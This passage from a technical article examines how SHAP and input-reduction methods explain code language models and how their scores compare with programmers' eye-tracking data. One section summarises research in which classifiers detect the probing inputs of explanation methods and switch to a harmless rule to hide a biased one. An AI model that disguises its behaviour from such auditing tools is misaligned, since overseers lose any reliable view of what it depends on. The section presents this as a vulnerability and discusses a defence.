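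Removing a whole statement also makes it less likely that the model can recover the missing information. GPT-4 matched code to descriptions correctly 62% of the time after DietCode removed 30% of the tokens, and 74% of the time after Wang and colleagues removed the same share with their own method, which cuts mostly symbols. They suggest that GPT-4 can restore missing punctuation but can't infer the content of a missing statement. However, scoring larger units gives less detail. A score for `return number % 2 == 0;` can't show whether `%` mattered more than `0`. Vitale and colleagues accept this loss in FeatureSHAP.

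Many researchers instead score small tokens and combine the results afterward. Adding and averaging can then give very different rankings if the units differ in length, as these invented scores for `isEven` show:

| Unit | Token scores | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `isEven` | 0.05, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| `number % 2 == 0` | 0.05, 0.15, 0.10, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| `boolean` | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

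Adding the scores ranks the return expression second, but averaging them ranks it last, behind `boolean`. Averages favor short units because a long one nearly always includes some tokens that do little. Adding can rank a unit highly just because it is long. For example, a logging statement of 40 tokens that score 0.01 each would get 0.40, more than the return expression. If a researcher adds absolute values, random errors can no longer cancel out, and even a useless statement will score highly if it is long enough.

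The same reversal appears in Wang and colleagues' results. Removing all method calls lowered CodeBERT's performance by 8.2%, compared with 3.8% for removing all control structures. But the method calls contain three times as many tokens, so the control structures mattered more per token. Both rankings are valid. A programmer deciding which category to cut from a prompt needs the total effect, and the per-token average shows where the information is most concentrated.

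Khati and colleagues sort influential tokens into categories such as conditionals and loops, and report that this reduces the explanations' uncertainty, measured as Shannon entropy, by more than half. Merging categories can never increase entropy, so some of this reduction would happen with any grouping. They also found that their small model relied on indentation and punctuation far more often than on conditional logic, but interpreting this count requires knowing how common each category is in the code.

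### How much code a model can lose

Instead of scoring every token, one can keep cutting until the model's answer changes. Rabin and colleagues did this with delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to shrink a file that crashes their software:

1. Split the code into parts and test whether any part on its own gives the same answer. If one does, discard the rest and start again with that part.
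2. Otherwise, test the code with each part removed in turn, and continue with any version that gives the same answer.
3. If no version does, split the code into smaller parts and repeat, down to single tokens.

The result is a piece of code in which removing any single token changes the model's answer. On Java methods they named correctly, Code2Vec and a similar model kept their predictions after losing, on average, 62% and 61% of the tokens. Two other models looked for places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. The variable names had to stay, but 94% of the other tokens could be removed without changing the prediction of one model, and 89% for the other, a Transformer. About as many tokens could be removed when a prediction was wrong as when it was correct.

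Rabin and colleagues conclude that the models relied on a few small patterns and largely ignored the rest. Another possible explanation is that a neural network can give a confident answer to input unlike anything it was trained on. In the `onCreate` example, the probability of the right name fell from 1.0 to 0.46 as tokens were cut, then rose to 0.86 after further cuts. The later cuts added no information, so the model must also have been reacting to the fragments left behind.

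In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), Suneja, Zheng and colleagues tested models that look for security flaws in C and C++ programs. They thought it unfair to feed a model random broken code, so they required every shortened version to compile and contain no new bug. The average reduction was 39% to 46%. That is less than Rabin and colleagues achieved, but the tasks and models were different, and the rule blocked many cuts.

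Because the shortened programs were valid code, they could be checked for the original flaw. On one set of artificial programs, the best model detected 99.7% of the flawed ones, but only 62.7% of them still contained the flaw after shortening. For the rest, the model still reported a flaw that was no longer there. Broken syntax can't explain this result, since the shortened programs compiled. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) also avoids broken syntax by following the language's grammar when cutting, and its method outperformed cutting that ignored syntax.

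A minimal piece of code is enough to get the same answer from the model, but it can leave out tokens the model used in the full code. If either the name `isEven` or the return expression is enough on its own, delta debugging keeps one and discards the other, depending on which it tests first. Shapley values would give credit to both. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) likewise found that different reduction techniques can give additional explanations for the same prediction.

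These reduction experiments used small models trained for a single task, so their percentages don't carry over to current models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies delta debugging to black-box language models, but to shorten the worked examples in a prompt. The closest evidence for a large model on code is Wang and colleagues' test of GPT-4, which is now old. Removing a random half of the tokens reduced its matching accuracy from 85% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Its summaries seemed to suffer less, as their word overlap with human descriptions fell from 5.50 to 4.96 out of 100. But a score that starts so low has little room to fall, and word overlap can't show whether the summaries still described the right program.

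## Does a high score mean that the model used the token?

Suppose a model summarizes `isEven` from its name N whenever the name is visible, and uses the return expression R only when the name is missing. The return expression is a slightly weaker clue, so $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(N) = 1$, $v(R) = 0.8$ and $v(N,R) = 1$. If the name is added first, it contributes 1 and the return expression contributes nothing. If the return expression is added first, it contributes 0.8 and the name contributes the other 0.2. SHAP averages the two orders, so it gives the name 0.6 and the return expression 0.4, even though removing the return expression from the full method leaves the value at 1.

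The score of 0.4 is calculated correctly. The return expression adds 0 when the name is visible and 0.8 when the name is hidden, and 0.4 is the average of the two. The null player property requires a score of zero only for a feature that makes no difference in either case.

The problem is that the two numbers are useful for different purposes. Someone who plans to run the model on code with scrambled names needs the 0.8, while someone who wants to know what this summary depended on needs the 0. Leave-one-out scoring gives the return expression 0, but it gives the name only 0.2, even though the name alone is enough for a perfect summary.

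### Credit for tokens that could not have changed the answer

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) treats scores like this 0.4 as mistakes. It calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. In the fallback example, the name alone is sufficient, while the return expression alone reaches only 0.8. The return expression is therefore irrelevant, but it still gets 40% of the credit.

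An irrelevant input can even rank first. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 only if the fourth input is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. If the first three are all 1, the function returns 0 whatever the fourth is. But when all four are 1, the fourth input scores 0.17 and the others −0.12 each. This happens because the calculation fills hidden inputs with random values. The function can return 1 only if the fourth input is 1, so revealing that input raises the average output while any of the others are hidden.

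A relevant feature can also score zero. In another of their functions, a selector decides whether the output copies input A or input B, like the condition in the Java expression `flag ? a : b`. Suppose the selector, A and B are all 1. Revealing the selector raises the average output if only B is known and lowers it by the same amount if only A is known, so its score is exactly 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of inputs. They didn't show that they are common. For the selector problem, their proof guarantees at least 14 functions of five inputs, out of about 4.3 billion. They describe their bounds as loose, so the real number may be far higher, but nothing in the proof concerns the functions that training produces. (The NeurIPS conference rejected the paper, as they disclose, and they recommend reading the reviews.)

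The objection carries over to language models of code, because code contains many clues that become important only when another clue is missing. But it doesn't necessarily show that Shapley's formula is at fault. *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same line of research, attributes the flaws solely to the value function. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) keep Shapley's formula and replace the value function with one based on sufficiency. In the simplest version, a subset is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The name would then score 1 and the return expression 0, as the critics wanted.

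For summaries, though, someone has to decide when two outputs count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance, and a small change in it can change the scores considerably. With a tolerance of 0.1, the return expression scores 0 because its 0.8 isn't close enough to 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, both features are sufficient and each scores 0.5. Black-box access can't establish sufficiency in the full sense, because that would require trying the name `isEven` with every possible program around it.

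Chen and Guo defend Shapley values. They replace each hidden word with a chosen baseline word and prove that the resulting scores satisfy several reasonable conditions. One of these, pairwise monotonicity, requires feature A to score at least as high as feature B if showing A and hiding B gives at least as high an output as the reverse, whatever else is visible. In the fallback example, $v(N)$ is larger than $v(R)$, so the name has to rank first, and it does.

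The condition gives a stronger guarantee for some value functions. Suppose one token is enough for a perfect summary no matter what else is hidden, and the comparator never goes above 1. Then no other token can outrank it. Log-odds have no such ceiling, because hiding a token can make a word more likely than it originally was. Létoffé and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong then:

| Inputs | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
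|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone fixes the output at 1. If unknown features are filled in at random, the average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only the first is known and 1.25 when only the second is known. Revealing the first feature therefore changes the average output by 0.25 if it is revealed first and by −0.25 if it is revealed second. These changes average to 0, so the first feature scores 0, while the second scores 0.25.

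So the axioms rule out some bad rankings. But they only allow inferences from a model's behavior to its scores, and people use SHAP to infer behavior from scores. Chen and Guo do this themselves with a sentence about Tesla in which "gross margin" scored 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04. They use pairwise monotonicity to conclude that "gross margin" matters more to the model, but the same scores could arise if "earnings" mattered more in some contexts and less in others. Their axioms also don't require the return expression in the fallback example to score zero. Chen and Guo also show that scores for different features in different models aren't comparable in general, so it would mean very little if names scored higher in one model than operators did in another.

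### Different models with the same scores

The scores 0.6 and 0.4 are compatible with very different behavior. In each of these three models, $v$ is 0 with both features hidden and 1 with both visible:

| Model | $v(N)$ | $v(R)$ | Score of N | Score of R | Drop when R is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back on R | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Uses N and R separately | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
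| Mostly needs both | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether removing the return expression would do nothing or ruin the summary. The return expression can also get different scores even when removing it has the same effect. If $v(R)$ in the fallback model were 0 instead of 0.8, the return expression would score 0, and if $v(R)$ were 1, it would score 0.5. With any of these three values, removing the return expression from the full method would make no difference.

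Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that, like SHAP, is complete (another name for efficient) and linear. Linear here means that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem concerns someone who uses a feature's score to guess how the output responds to changes in that feature near the actual input, such as whether it responds at all. Her worst-case rate of detecting a response when there is one and her worst-case rate of correctly finding none can't add up to more than 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

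The proof shows how to construct a model with any chosen behavior near the actual input and any chosen score for a feature. The construction keeps the model's behavior near that input fixed and changes its outputs elsewhere, in the region that supplies the values for hidden features, until the feature gets the chosen score. A feature can therefore have the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways when it changes.

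Some of this doesn't fit code. The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. It also counts a method as successful only if it works on every model in a broad class, and training may never produce the models on which it fails. In their experiments, however, SHAP was close to random guessing for most of the neural networks they trained on tables and images, which suggests that trained models often have the problem too. Those experiments changed a numerical feature by up to a set share of its range, from 1% to 50%, which can't be done to a token such as `isEven`. The table above doesn't rely on any of these assumptions. Its feature is either visible or hidden, and the same scores still fit three answers.

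Even if a token type scores zero in thousands of programs, the model may still use it. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a function that clearly depends on a feature whose score is zero on every input that can actually occur. As in the previous proof, the function's values on impossible inputs cancel out its values on real ones.

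They also prove that a partial repair works. If a feature scores zero on all combinations of the features' values, including combinations that never occur, then the function does not depend on it. In tabular data, one can sample such combinations by shuffling each column separately, and a small average score then justifies dropping the feature. This holds for Kernel SHAP even if it estimates the Shapley values poorly.

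This test does answer the pessimists, but it suits code poorly because shuffling the tokens at each position among many Java methods produces gibberish. A model might ignore semicolons in every real program and still react to them in gibberish, so the test would rarely show that a token went unused.

### Tokens that replace each other and tokens that need each other

What the scores leave out in the table of three models is the interaction between the two features:

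$$I = v(N,R) - v(N) - v(R) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is −0.8 for the fallback model, 0 for the model that uses the features separately, and +0.8 for the model that mostly requires both. A negative value means that the features are redundant, with each supplying much of what the other would. Reporting the interaction alongside the two scores therefore distinguishes the three models.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case of inputs that matter only together. The model in its example multiplies its inputs, each of which averages zero. Hiding any input makes the expected product zero, so all the inputs get the same score. If two inputs are 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each scores 5. Similarly, if a model wrote "even" only when both `%` and `2` were visible, each token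 would score 0.5, the same as if it contributed half of the summary on its own.

Chen and Guo report the numbers behind a real case. They had a language model sort companies into industries and looked at how likely it was to choose finance:

| Description | Probability of finance |
|---|---|
| The company is a leading marketplace | 0.16 |
| ... AI marketplace | 0.03 |
| ... lending marketplace | 0.82 |
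| ... AI lending marketplace | 0.33 |

The word "AI" scores −0.31, which is the average of two quite different effects. It lowers the probability by 0.13 when "lending" is absent and by 0.49 when "lending" is present, as it was in the actual sentence.

Redundancy causes a further problem because the scores depend on whether the researcher treats redundant clues as one feature or several. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley's rule divides credit only after someone has chosen the features and decided what hiding one means. They show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the other features' scores, even if the model's predictions stay the same.

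Suppose the code given to the fallback model also contains a comment saying "divisible by two", which is as good a clue as the return expression. If the researcher treats the comment and the return expression as one feature, the name scores 0.6 and the pair scores 0.4. If she scores them separately, the name scores 0.47 and the other two score 0.27 each, or 0.53 together. The name now scores less than the other two combined, although the model and the code are the same.

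This objection applies fully to code, because a program has no predefined features like the columns in a bank's table of applicants, and the same fact may appear in a name, a comment and an expression. The best reply is that a choice of game isn't a defect if it suits the question. A researcher can choose the features before seeing any scores and report the ranking under more than one grouping of tokens.

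Grouping features also helps with interactions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can't represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can. But someone has to find the groups, and a 200-token method has 19,900 pairs of tokens and about 1.3 million triples, so explainers like SPEX assume that only a few combinations matter. A pair that looks redundant needs only a small test, which hides each token alone and then both together. If the model still produces the summary when either token is hidden, but not when both are, then either token was enough.

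### When a model treats masked input differently

All of these problems can arise in a model that nobody has tampered with, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) show in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can make things worse. They built classifiers that judged people entirely by race or sex when given ordinary records, but switched to a harmless rule when given records that looked like the artificial ones an explanation method generates. In a dataset of criminal defendants, SHAP stopped ranking race first for 84% of them when the harmless rule used a single unrelated feature. The disguise failed when the classifier was bad at telling artificial records from real ones.

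These tests used only tabular data. The first step would be easy for a language model's developer, since a Java method full of ellipses looks nothing like normal code. The developer would also need a reason to hide what the model relies on, and the experiment is no evidence that any provider does so. For most research on code models, the bigger concern is how a model that wasn't built to deceive reacts to damaged code.

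The defense is similar in both cases. If every altered program is valid and looks ordinary, as it does after a sensible renaming, the model has much less reason to treat it as a special case. This removes the most obvious signal, but a model could still recognize the particular programs used in the study.

### The same behavior from different computations

Even the full list of values, with no averaging, leaves open how a network produced them. Here are two ways to build the fallback model:

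- Network A looks for an informative name. If it finds one, it writes the summary from that and never works out what the return expression does. Otherwise it analyzes the return expression.
- Network B always analyzes both. It reaches a confidence of 1 from the name and 0.8 from the return expression, and writes the summary from whichever is higher.

Both networks produce 0, 1, 0.8 and 1 for the four subsets, so SHAP gives them the same scores, as would any other method that relies only on these values. Yet only network B "used" the return expression, in the ordinary sense of the word, to work out an answer. The expression scores 0.4 in both networks, so the score can't be read as a degree of use.

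A researcher with white-box access could look for activations that track what the return expression computes while the method's name is also visible. Only network B would have them. With black-box access, she can make claims about what the output depends on, so she should write "the summary changes when we rename the method" rather than "the model reads the name first".

### Checking one claim by editing the code

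A claim about dependence is often easy to test directly. Suppose SHAP ranks the name of `isEven` first and the return expression second, and a researcher suspects that the model follows the name even when the body disagrees. She can write four versions of the method, all valid Java, and compare the summaries:

| Name | Return expression | If the model follows the name | If the model follows the body |
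|---|---|---|---|
| `isEven` | `number % 2 == 0` | Even | Even |
| `m` | `number % 2 == 0` | Even | Even |
| `m` | `number % 3 == 0` | Divisible by three | Divisible by three |
| `isEven` | `number % 3 == 0` | Even | Divisible by three |

The second and third versions check that the model can use the arithmetic when it has to. Only the last version can separate the two explanations, because its name and return expression conflict. If the model writes "Despite its name, checks whether a number is divisible by three", the return expression clearly affected the summary even though the name was visible. If it writes "even", the summary followed the name, but networks A and B would both produce that result.

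She should run each version several times, since the wording may vary by chance. She should also include a version with a harmless edit, such as renaming `number` to `value`, to see how much that alone changes the summary. Five versions with ten runs each take 50 calls, a small fraction of the number Kernel SHAP makes by default, and she couldn't answer this question with SHAP anyway.

Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend, in general terms, defining the task and then querying the model about it directly. They prove that repeated queries can detect whether an output responds to a feature, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. A broad search takes many queries. In their example with ten features, detecting a response at least 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000. Testing an edit to a program takes fewer because the researcher already knows which change she cares about.

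SHAP is useful for deciding which edits to try. Chen and Guo found that their industry model gave Voleon, a hedge fund, a 64% probability of being in technology and only a 14% probability of being in finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" scored 0.50 for technology, far more than anything else in the description. They suggest that the model may need more training on financial text. Before training it further, one could replace the phrase with "statistical methods" and see whether the label changes.

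An edit tests only the claim it was designed for. If the model follows a misleading name in `isEven`, it may still rely on the body when a method is longer or has a vague name. To learn how the model treats names in general, a researcher would have to make the same kind of edit in many methods and report how often the summary followed the name.

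## Do SHAP scores match where programmers look when they summarize code?

One can also compare SHAP's ranking with what people do, instead of editing code to test a score against the model. Li and colleagues recorded where programmers looked while summarizing Java methods and ran SHAP on language models that summarized the same methods. They found no significant relationship between SHAP's scores and where the programmers looked. They had hypothesized that a sufficiently large model might learn to focus on the same parts of code as people, which would make it possible to explain the model's behavior in human terms. They presented the study at the ICPC conference in 2024, in a track for replications and negative results.

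### Eye tracking as a measure of focus

An eye tracker records where on a screen a person is looking. When people read, their eyes jump from place to place and rest in between. Researchers call a rest of about 100 to 300 milliseconds a fixation, and they treat fixations as a sign of attention because most mental processing happens during them. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EyeLayer*, this practice relies on the "eye-mind assumption" from the psychology of reading, that the length of a fixation reflects how long a person needs to process what she is looking at.

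Li and colleagues used eye-tracking recordings of 27 programmers, who each read 24 or 25 Java methods and wrote a summary of each one. The 671 recordings covered 68 methods, with about ten programmers per method. Two of the researchers discarded the data for five summaries that showed no understanding of the code. The team then calculated the average number and duration of fixations on each AST token, leaving out brackets, semicolons and similar symbols.

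Eye tracking is imprecise at the level of single tokens. *Follow-up Attention*, which used a similar device, estimates that a developer can see about seven characters across and three lines down without moving her eyes, so it spreads each fixation over the neighboring characters and lines. In `number % 2 == 0`, a look at `%` also takes in the `2` and the end of `number`, and the recording can't show which she was thinking about.

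Programmers also differ in where they look. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (Su and McMillan, 2026) compared each programmer's gaze with that of the others in the same study. The rank correlations were 0.38 and 0.46 in two studies where people described Java code, and 0.29 in one where they looked for bugs in C programs. These differences matter less for Li and colleagues, who averaged over about ten people. If any two programmers' rankings correlated at 0.4, the averages of two separate groups of ten would correlate at about 0.87 by the Spearman–Brown formula. So if SHAP scores hardly correlate with the averages, differences between programmers are unlikely to be the reason.

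### Scoring the same tokens with SHAP

The study covered six model setups, all using models that are now old. Three used OpenAI models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 with two human-written summaries in the prompt as examples. The others used StarCoder (a code model with 15.5 billion parameters), the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, and NeuralCodeSum (NCS), an earlier model built specifically for summarizing code.

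SHAP's TeacherForcing class gives a score $v_{i,o}$ for the effect of each input token $i$ on each summary token $o$. Li and colleagues dropped the signs and added the scores over the whole summary:

$$v_i = \sum_o |v_{i,o}|$$

They then averaged these totals over the model tokens that make up each AST token. Suppose the `Even` in `isEven` raises the log-odds of "even" by 2.0 and lowers those of "Checks" by 0.3. It gets 2.3. If `is` gets 0.1, the whole name scores 1.2, and a `%` with a total of 1.4 ranks above it. (Li and colleagues say that keeping the signs gave similar results.)

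This average doesn't match the human measure very well. A long name takes up more of the screen, so it tends to collect more fixations, and the fixation counts don't correct for that. But averaging tends to lower the SHAP score of a long name, so long names could rank high for people and low for models even if both relied on them equally. The paper doesn't report how the results would change if the scores were summed instead.

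### Little agreement with people

For each method, Li and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the programmers' ranking of the AST tokens and each model's. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, with GPT-4's agreement with the other models for comparison:

| Model | With fixation duration | With fixation count | With GPT-4's SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.11 ± 0.41 | 0.01 ± 0.45 | |
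| GPT-3.5 with examples | −0.13 ± 0.42 | −0.24 ± 0.33 | 0.68 ± 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.09 ± 0.52 | −0.10 ± 0.48 | 0.76 ± 0.12 |
| StarCoder | −0.18 ± 0.48 | −0.31 ± 0.29 | 0.67 ± 0.14 |
| Code Llama | −0.18 ± 0.42 | −0.13 ± 0.43 | 0.67 ± 0.14 |
| NCS | −0.24 ± 0.40 | −0.33 ± 0.33 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |

Across all pairs of models, the means range from 0.55 to 0.76. Showing GPT-3.5 two human summaries made its summaries more like human ones, but didn't bring its SHAP scores closer to where programmers looked.

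The means cover only the methods for which the correlation was statistically significant ($p \le 0.05$). The correlation between any two models was significant for 85% of the methods, but the correlation between people and any one model was significant for at most 22% (15 of the 68). The table therefore doesn't show the average correlation between people and GPT-4 over all the methods, and the paper doesn't report it.

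Li and colleagues also note that most of the significant correlations were near 0.5 or −0.5, with few in between, and suggest that the relationship varies a lot from method to method. But the significance filter would produce that gap anyway. In a method with 20 AST tokens, a correlation has to be above 0.44 or below −0.44 to count as significant, so weaker ones are left out of the average. Three correlations of 0.42 for every five of −0.42 would give GPT-4's mean of −0.11 and standard deviation of 0.41.

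The low share of significant methods does not by itself show that people and models focus on different tokens, because a weak but consistent match could also produce it. If every method had 30 AST tokens and the true correlation between people and a model were 0.2 throughout, only about 18% of the methods would reach significance, which is within the range that Li and colleagues found. But nearly all of the significant correlations would then be positive, so the mixed signs rule out such a match.

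Chance could produce the mixed signs, so they don't establish that models follow people on some methods and do the opposite on others. The paper doesn't report how many correlations with fixation duration were significant, but the p-values of a later test are consistent with 48 of the 408 model-method pairs, or 12%. If there were no relationship and every token were an independent observation, one would expect 5%.

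The tokens in a method aren't independent, though. Fixations land on several neighboring tokens at once, and SHAP's default algorithm for text often divides a group's credit equally among its tokens. If 30 tokens carried only as much independent information as 15, about 19% of the methods would look significant by chance, with positive and negative correlations equally common. So the results give no good reason to believe in a real relationship, positive or negative, for any particular method.

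### Where people and models differ

Li and colleagues sorted the AST tokens into 18 categories, added up the focus on each category, and averaged the totals across the six models. The models put more weight than programmers did on comments, return values, literals and assignments, and less on method calls and on variables and methods defined elsewhere in the project.

One plausible explanation is that a comment may already contain half the summary, so a model can borrow from it. A programmer may look longer at a call to an unfamiliar method because it is hard to interpret without seeing the method. The extra time then reflects how hard the call is to understand, and her summary may not use the call at all.

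The chart also shows relative differences, so the size of a bar depends on how much people looked at that category. If comments received 2% of programmers' attention and 6% of a model's, the difference would be 200%, even though the gap is only four percentage points.

### Why the models agree with each other

The models' agreement with one another is the strongest result in the study. Li and colleagues find this intuitive because all six are Transformers, but architecture doesn't determine which tokens a model relies on. Training could teach one Transformer to copy names and another to rely on function bodies. Similar training data would be a better explanation, and the agreement could also come partly from SHAP.

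OpenAI's models return text, so the TeacherForcing class needs a similarity model to turn their summaries into log-odds. The paper doesn't name the similarity model or link to the study's code, and a web search finds no replication package. The paper describes all six models as black-box functions, so the log-odds for the open ones may also have come from the similarity model, even though their own probabilities were available.

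A shared similarity model could make the scores more alike. For example, if it can easily predict the word "even" from almost any text about numbers, "even" will contribute little to the scores, whichever model wrote the summary. But the similarity model can't create the agreement alone, because it isn't given the code. The models' summaries must also have changed in response to similar masks.

That could happen because hiding certain tokens damages the code so badly that every model reacts. Grouping tokens could add to the effect. If SHAP divides one group's credit among 3 tokens and another's among 12, the tokens in the smaller group will tend to have larger absolute scores, even in two models that have nothing in common. Averaging over AST tokens also favors short ones in the same way for every model. These effects don't apply to programmers' gaze, so they could raise the agreement between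 models without raising their agreement with people.

The correlations alone don't show how much of the similarity between models' scores comes from the method. The three OpenAI setups agree with each other at 0.68 to 0.76, slightly more than they do with StarCoder and Code Llama, at 0.62 to 0.67. This could be because only the OpenAI setups shared a similarity model, or because their models are related, since two of the setups use the same model with different prompts. NCS wrote noticeably worse summaries than the others, yet its scores correlate with theirs at 0.55 to 0.59. Li and colleagues conclude that something other than feature attribution must matter more for quality, but a bad model would also get similar scores if the method produced much of the similarity.

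A simple check would be to compute GPT-4's SHAP scores twice, once with ellipses as the mask and once with consistent renaming. If its ellipsis scores were closer to StarCoder's ellipsis scores than to its own renaming scores, the choice of mask would affect the scores more than the choice of model.

### Do models that match people write better summaries?

A human expert rated every generated summary on four criteria. Li and colleagues then tested whether the ratings were higher when a model's SHAP scores correlated more strongly with fixation duration:

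| | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's $\rho$ | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| p-value | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

None of these correlations is close to significant. But the test again used only the 48 pairs with a significant match or mismatch, which is too few to reliably detect a modest effect. If the true correlation were 0.2, the test would miss it almost three times out of four. The correlation would have to be about 0.4 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The result for completeness is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.40.

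Discarding the other 360 pairs made the test much less sensitive than it had to be. With all 408, it could have detected a correlation of about 0.14 with 80% reliability, or somewhat less because the six models summarized the same methods. Pairs with a weak correlation between gaze and SHAP scores didn't need to be left out, because a weak correlation is still a valid measurement of how well the two match. The study does rule out a strong link between human-like scores and good summaries, at least for these models and one rater.

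### Two readings of the result

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. SHAP may be a poor measure of what a model focuses on, or models may really process code differently from people. The study can't decide between them because it never checks either SHAP or the models separately. With `isEven`, suppose programmers spend most of their time on the return expression. The match between gaze and SHAP then depends on two unknowns:

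| The model relies on | SHAP ranks the right part first | SHAP ranks the wrong part first |
|---|---|---|
| The name | Mismatch with gaze | Match with gaze |
| The return expression | Match with gaze | Mismatch with gaze |

A mismatch could mean that SHAP correctly describes a model that copies names, or that it wrongly describes one that uses the function body. A match would have been just as ambiguous, because SHAP could also produce one by wrongly describing a model that ignores the body.

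Programmers may not rely most on the tokens they look at longest, so the correlation between SHAP scores and gaze could be low even if SHAP was right and the model relied on the same tokens as people.

Li and colleagues also suggest looking for other measures of model focus that align better with human attention. Choosing a measure this way is risky because a researcher who tries ten measures and keeps the one closest to human gaze will find that models resemble people, whether or not they do. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible explanations applies here.

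An experiment on the models could separate the two explanations. A researcher could start by deleting the comments, since their SHAP scores were higher than the attention programmers gave them, and removing them doesn't break the code. If the summaries of the 68 methods then got worse or changed in content, the SHAP scores would be right that the models use comments, even though programmers look at them less. If the summaries stayed the same, either the scores would be wrong or the models could get the same information from the remaining code, which the researcher could check by also renaming the identifiers.

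### Comparisons that use attention weights

Other researchers have compared where programmers look with models' attention weights, and most of them found a better match. Paltenghi and Pradel (2021), in *Thinking Like a Developer?*, collected 1,508 attention maps from 91 people who were summarizing code. Their interface blurred all the code except the part the person pointed at. Copy attention, which some models use to choose input words to repeat in the output, correlated with human attention at 0.49 and 0.47, but regular attention was mostly uncorrelated with it.

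So two measures of the same kind of model led to opposite conclusions about whether models focus on the same code as people. Li and colleagues cite only the result for regular attention. The result for copy attention is less surprising, because people writing a summary tend to look at the words they are about to reuse.

In *Where to Look When Repairing Code?*, Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel (2023) had 27 developers fix bugs in short Java programs in a similar blurred editor. They compared the developers with two repair models, SequenceR and Recoder. *Follow-up Attention* tracked the eyes of 25 developers over 92 sessions in which they answered questions about code, such as whether two threads could wait for each other forever. It compared the developers with three open models, CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, which answered the same questions.

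| Study | Task | Human measure | Model measure | People and models | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paltenghi and Pradel | Summarizing | Blurred code | Copy attention | 0.49 and 0.47 | |
| Paltenghi and Pradel | Summarizing | Blurred code | Regular attention | Mostly uncorrelated | |
| Huber and colleagues | Fixing bugs | Blurred code | Attention | 0.35 and 0.44 | 0.56 |
| *Follow-up Attention* | Answering questions | Eye tracker | Attention | 0.07 to 0.22 | 0.51 |
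| Li and colleagues | Summarizing | Eye tracker | SHAP | −0.33 to 0.01, significant methods only | Not reported |

These studies don't establish that attention weights measure focus better than SHAP does, because they also differ in their tasks, code, people and models. None of the four tried both measures on the same model with the same human data. (Kou and colleagues did, but with words that programmers had marked in task descriptions.) Researchers also disagree about how to measure programmers' focus. *Follow-up Attention* objects that blurring forces people to explore code in an unnatural way, while Huber and colleagues cite experiments in which blurring and eye tracking gave similar results.

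Even a moderate correlation can hide large differences. SequenceR and Recoder had similar correlations with people, but SequenceR put 67% of its attention on the line with the bug and Recoder put only 13% there, compared with 37% for the developers. The developers fixed the bug in 67% of their attempts, while fewer than 3% of the models' proposed fixes were correct.

Some of the match may come from the code's layout. In a second test, *Follow-up Attention* predicted which line a developer would look at next. Its best attention-based method had a mean correlation of 0.49 with the developers' movements, while a rule that ignored the code and favored nearby lines reached 0.48. Li and colleagues don't report a baseline like this, which any comparison between people and models needs. If token position alone predicted gaze well, a model measure could match people just by favoring the same parts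 of the page.

### Models trained on programmers' gaze

If human gaze carries useful information about code, training a model on it might improve the model's summaries. Zhang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Li and colleagues' null result, tried this by adding a small module called EyeLayer to existing language models. It predicts up to three regions of the code where a programmer would look and adjusts the model's internal representation of the tokens there. They trained it on 625 recordings from 27 programmers and about 16,500 pairs of Java methods and descriptions.

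The summaries improved on every measure. The table shows BLEU-4, a score out of 100 for the overlap between a model's wording and a human reference:

| Model | Trained without EyeLayer | Trained with EyeLayer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 14.31 | 16.18 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 15.64 | 16.86 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 13.36 | 15.12 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 15.24 | 17.22 |
| CodeBERT, 125 million | 14.35 | 15.39 |

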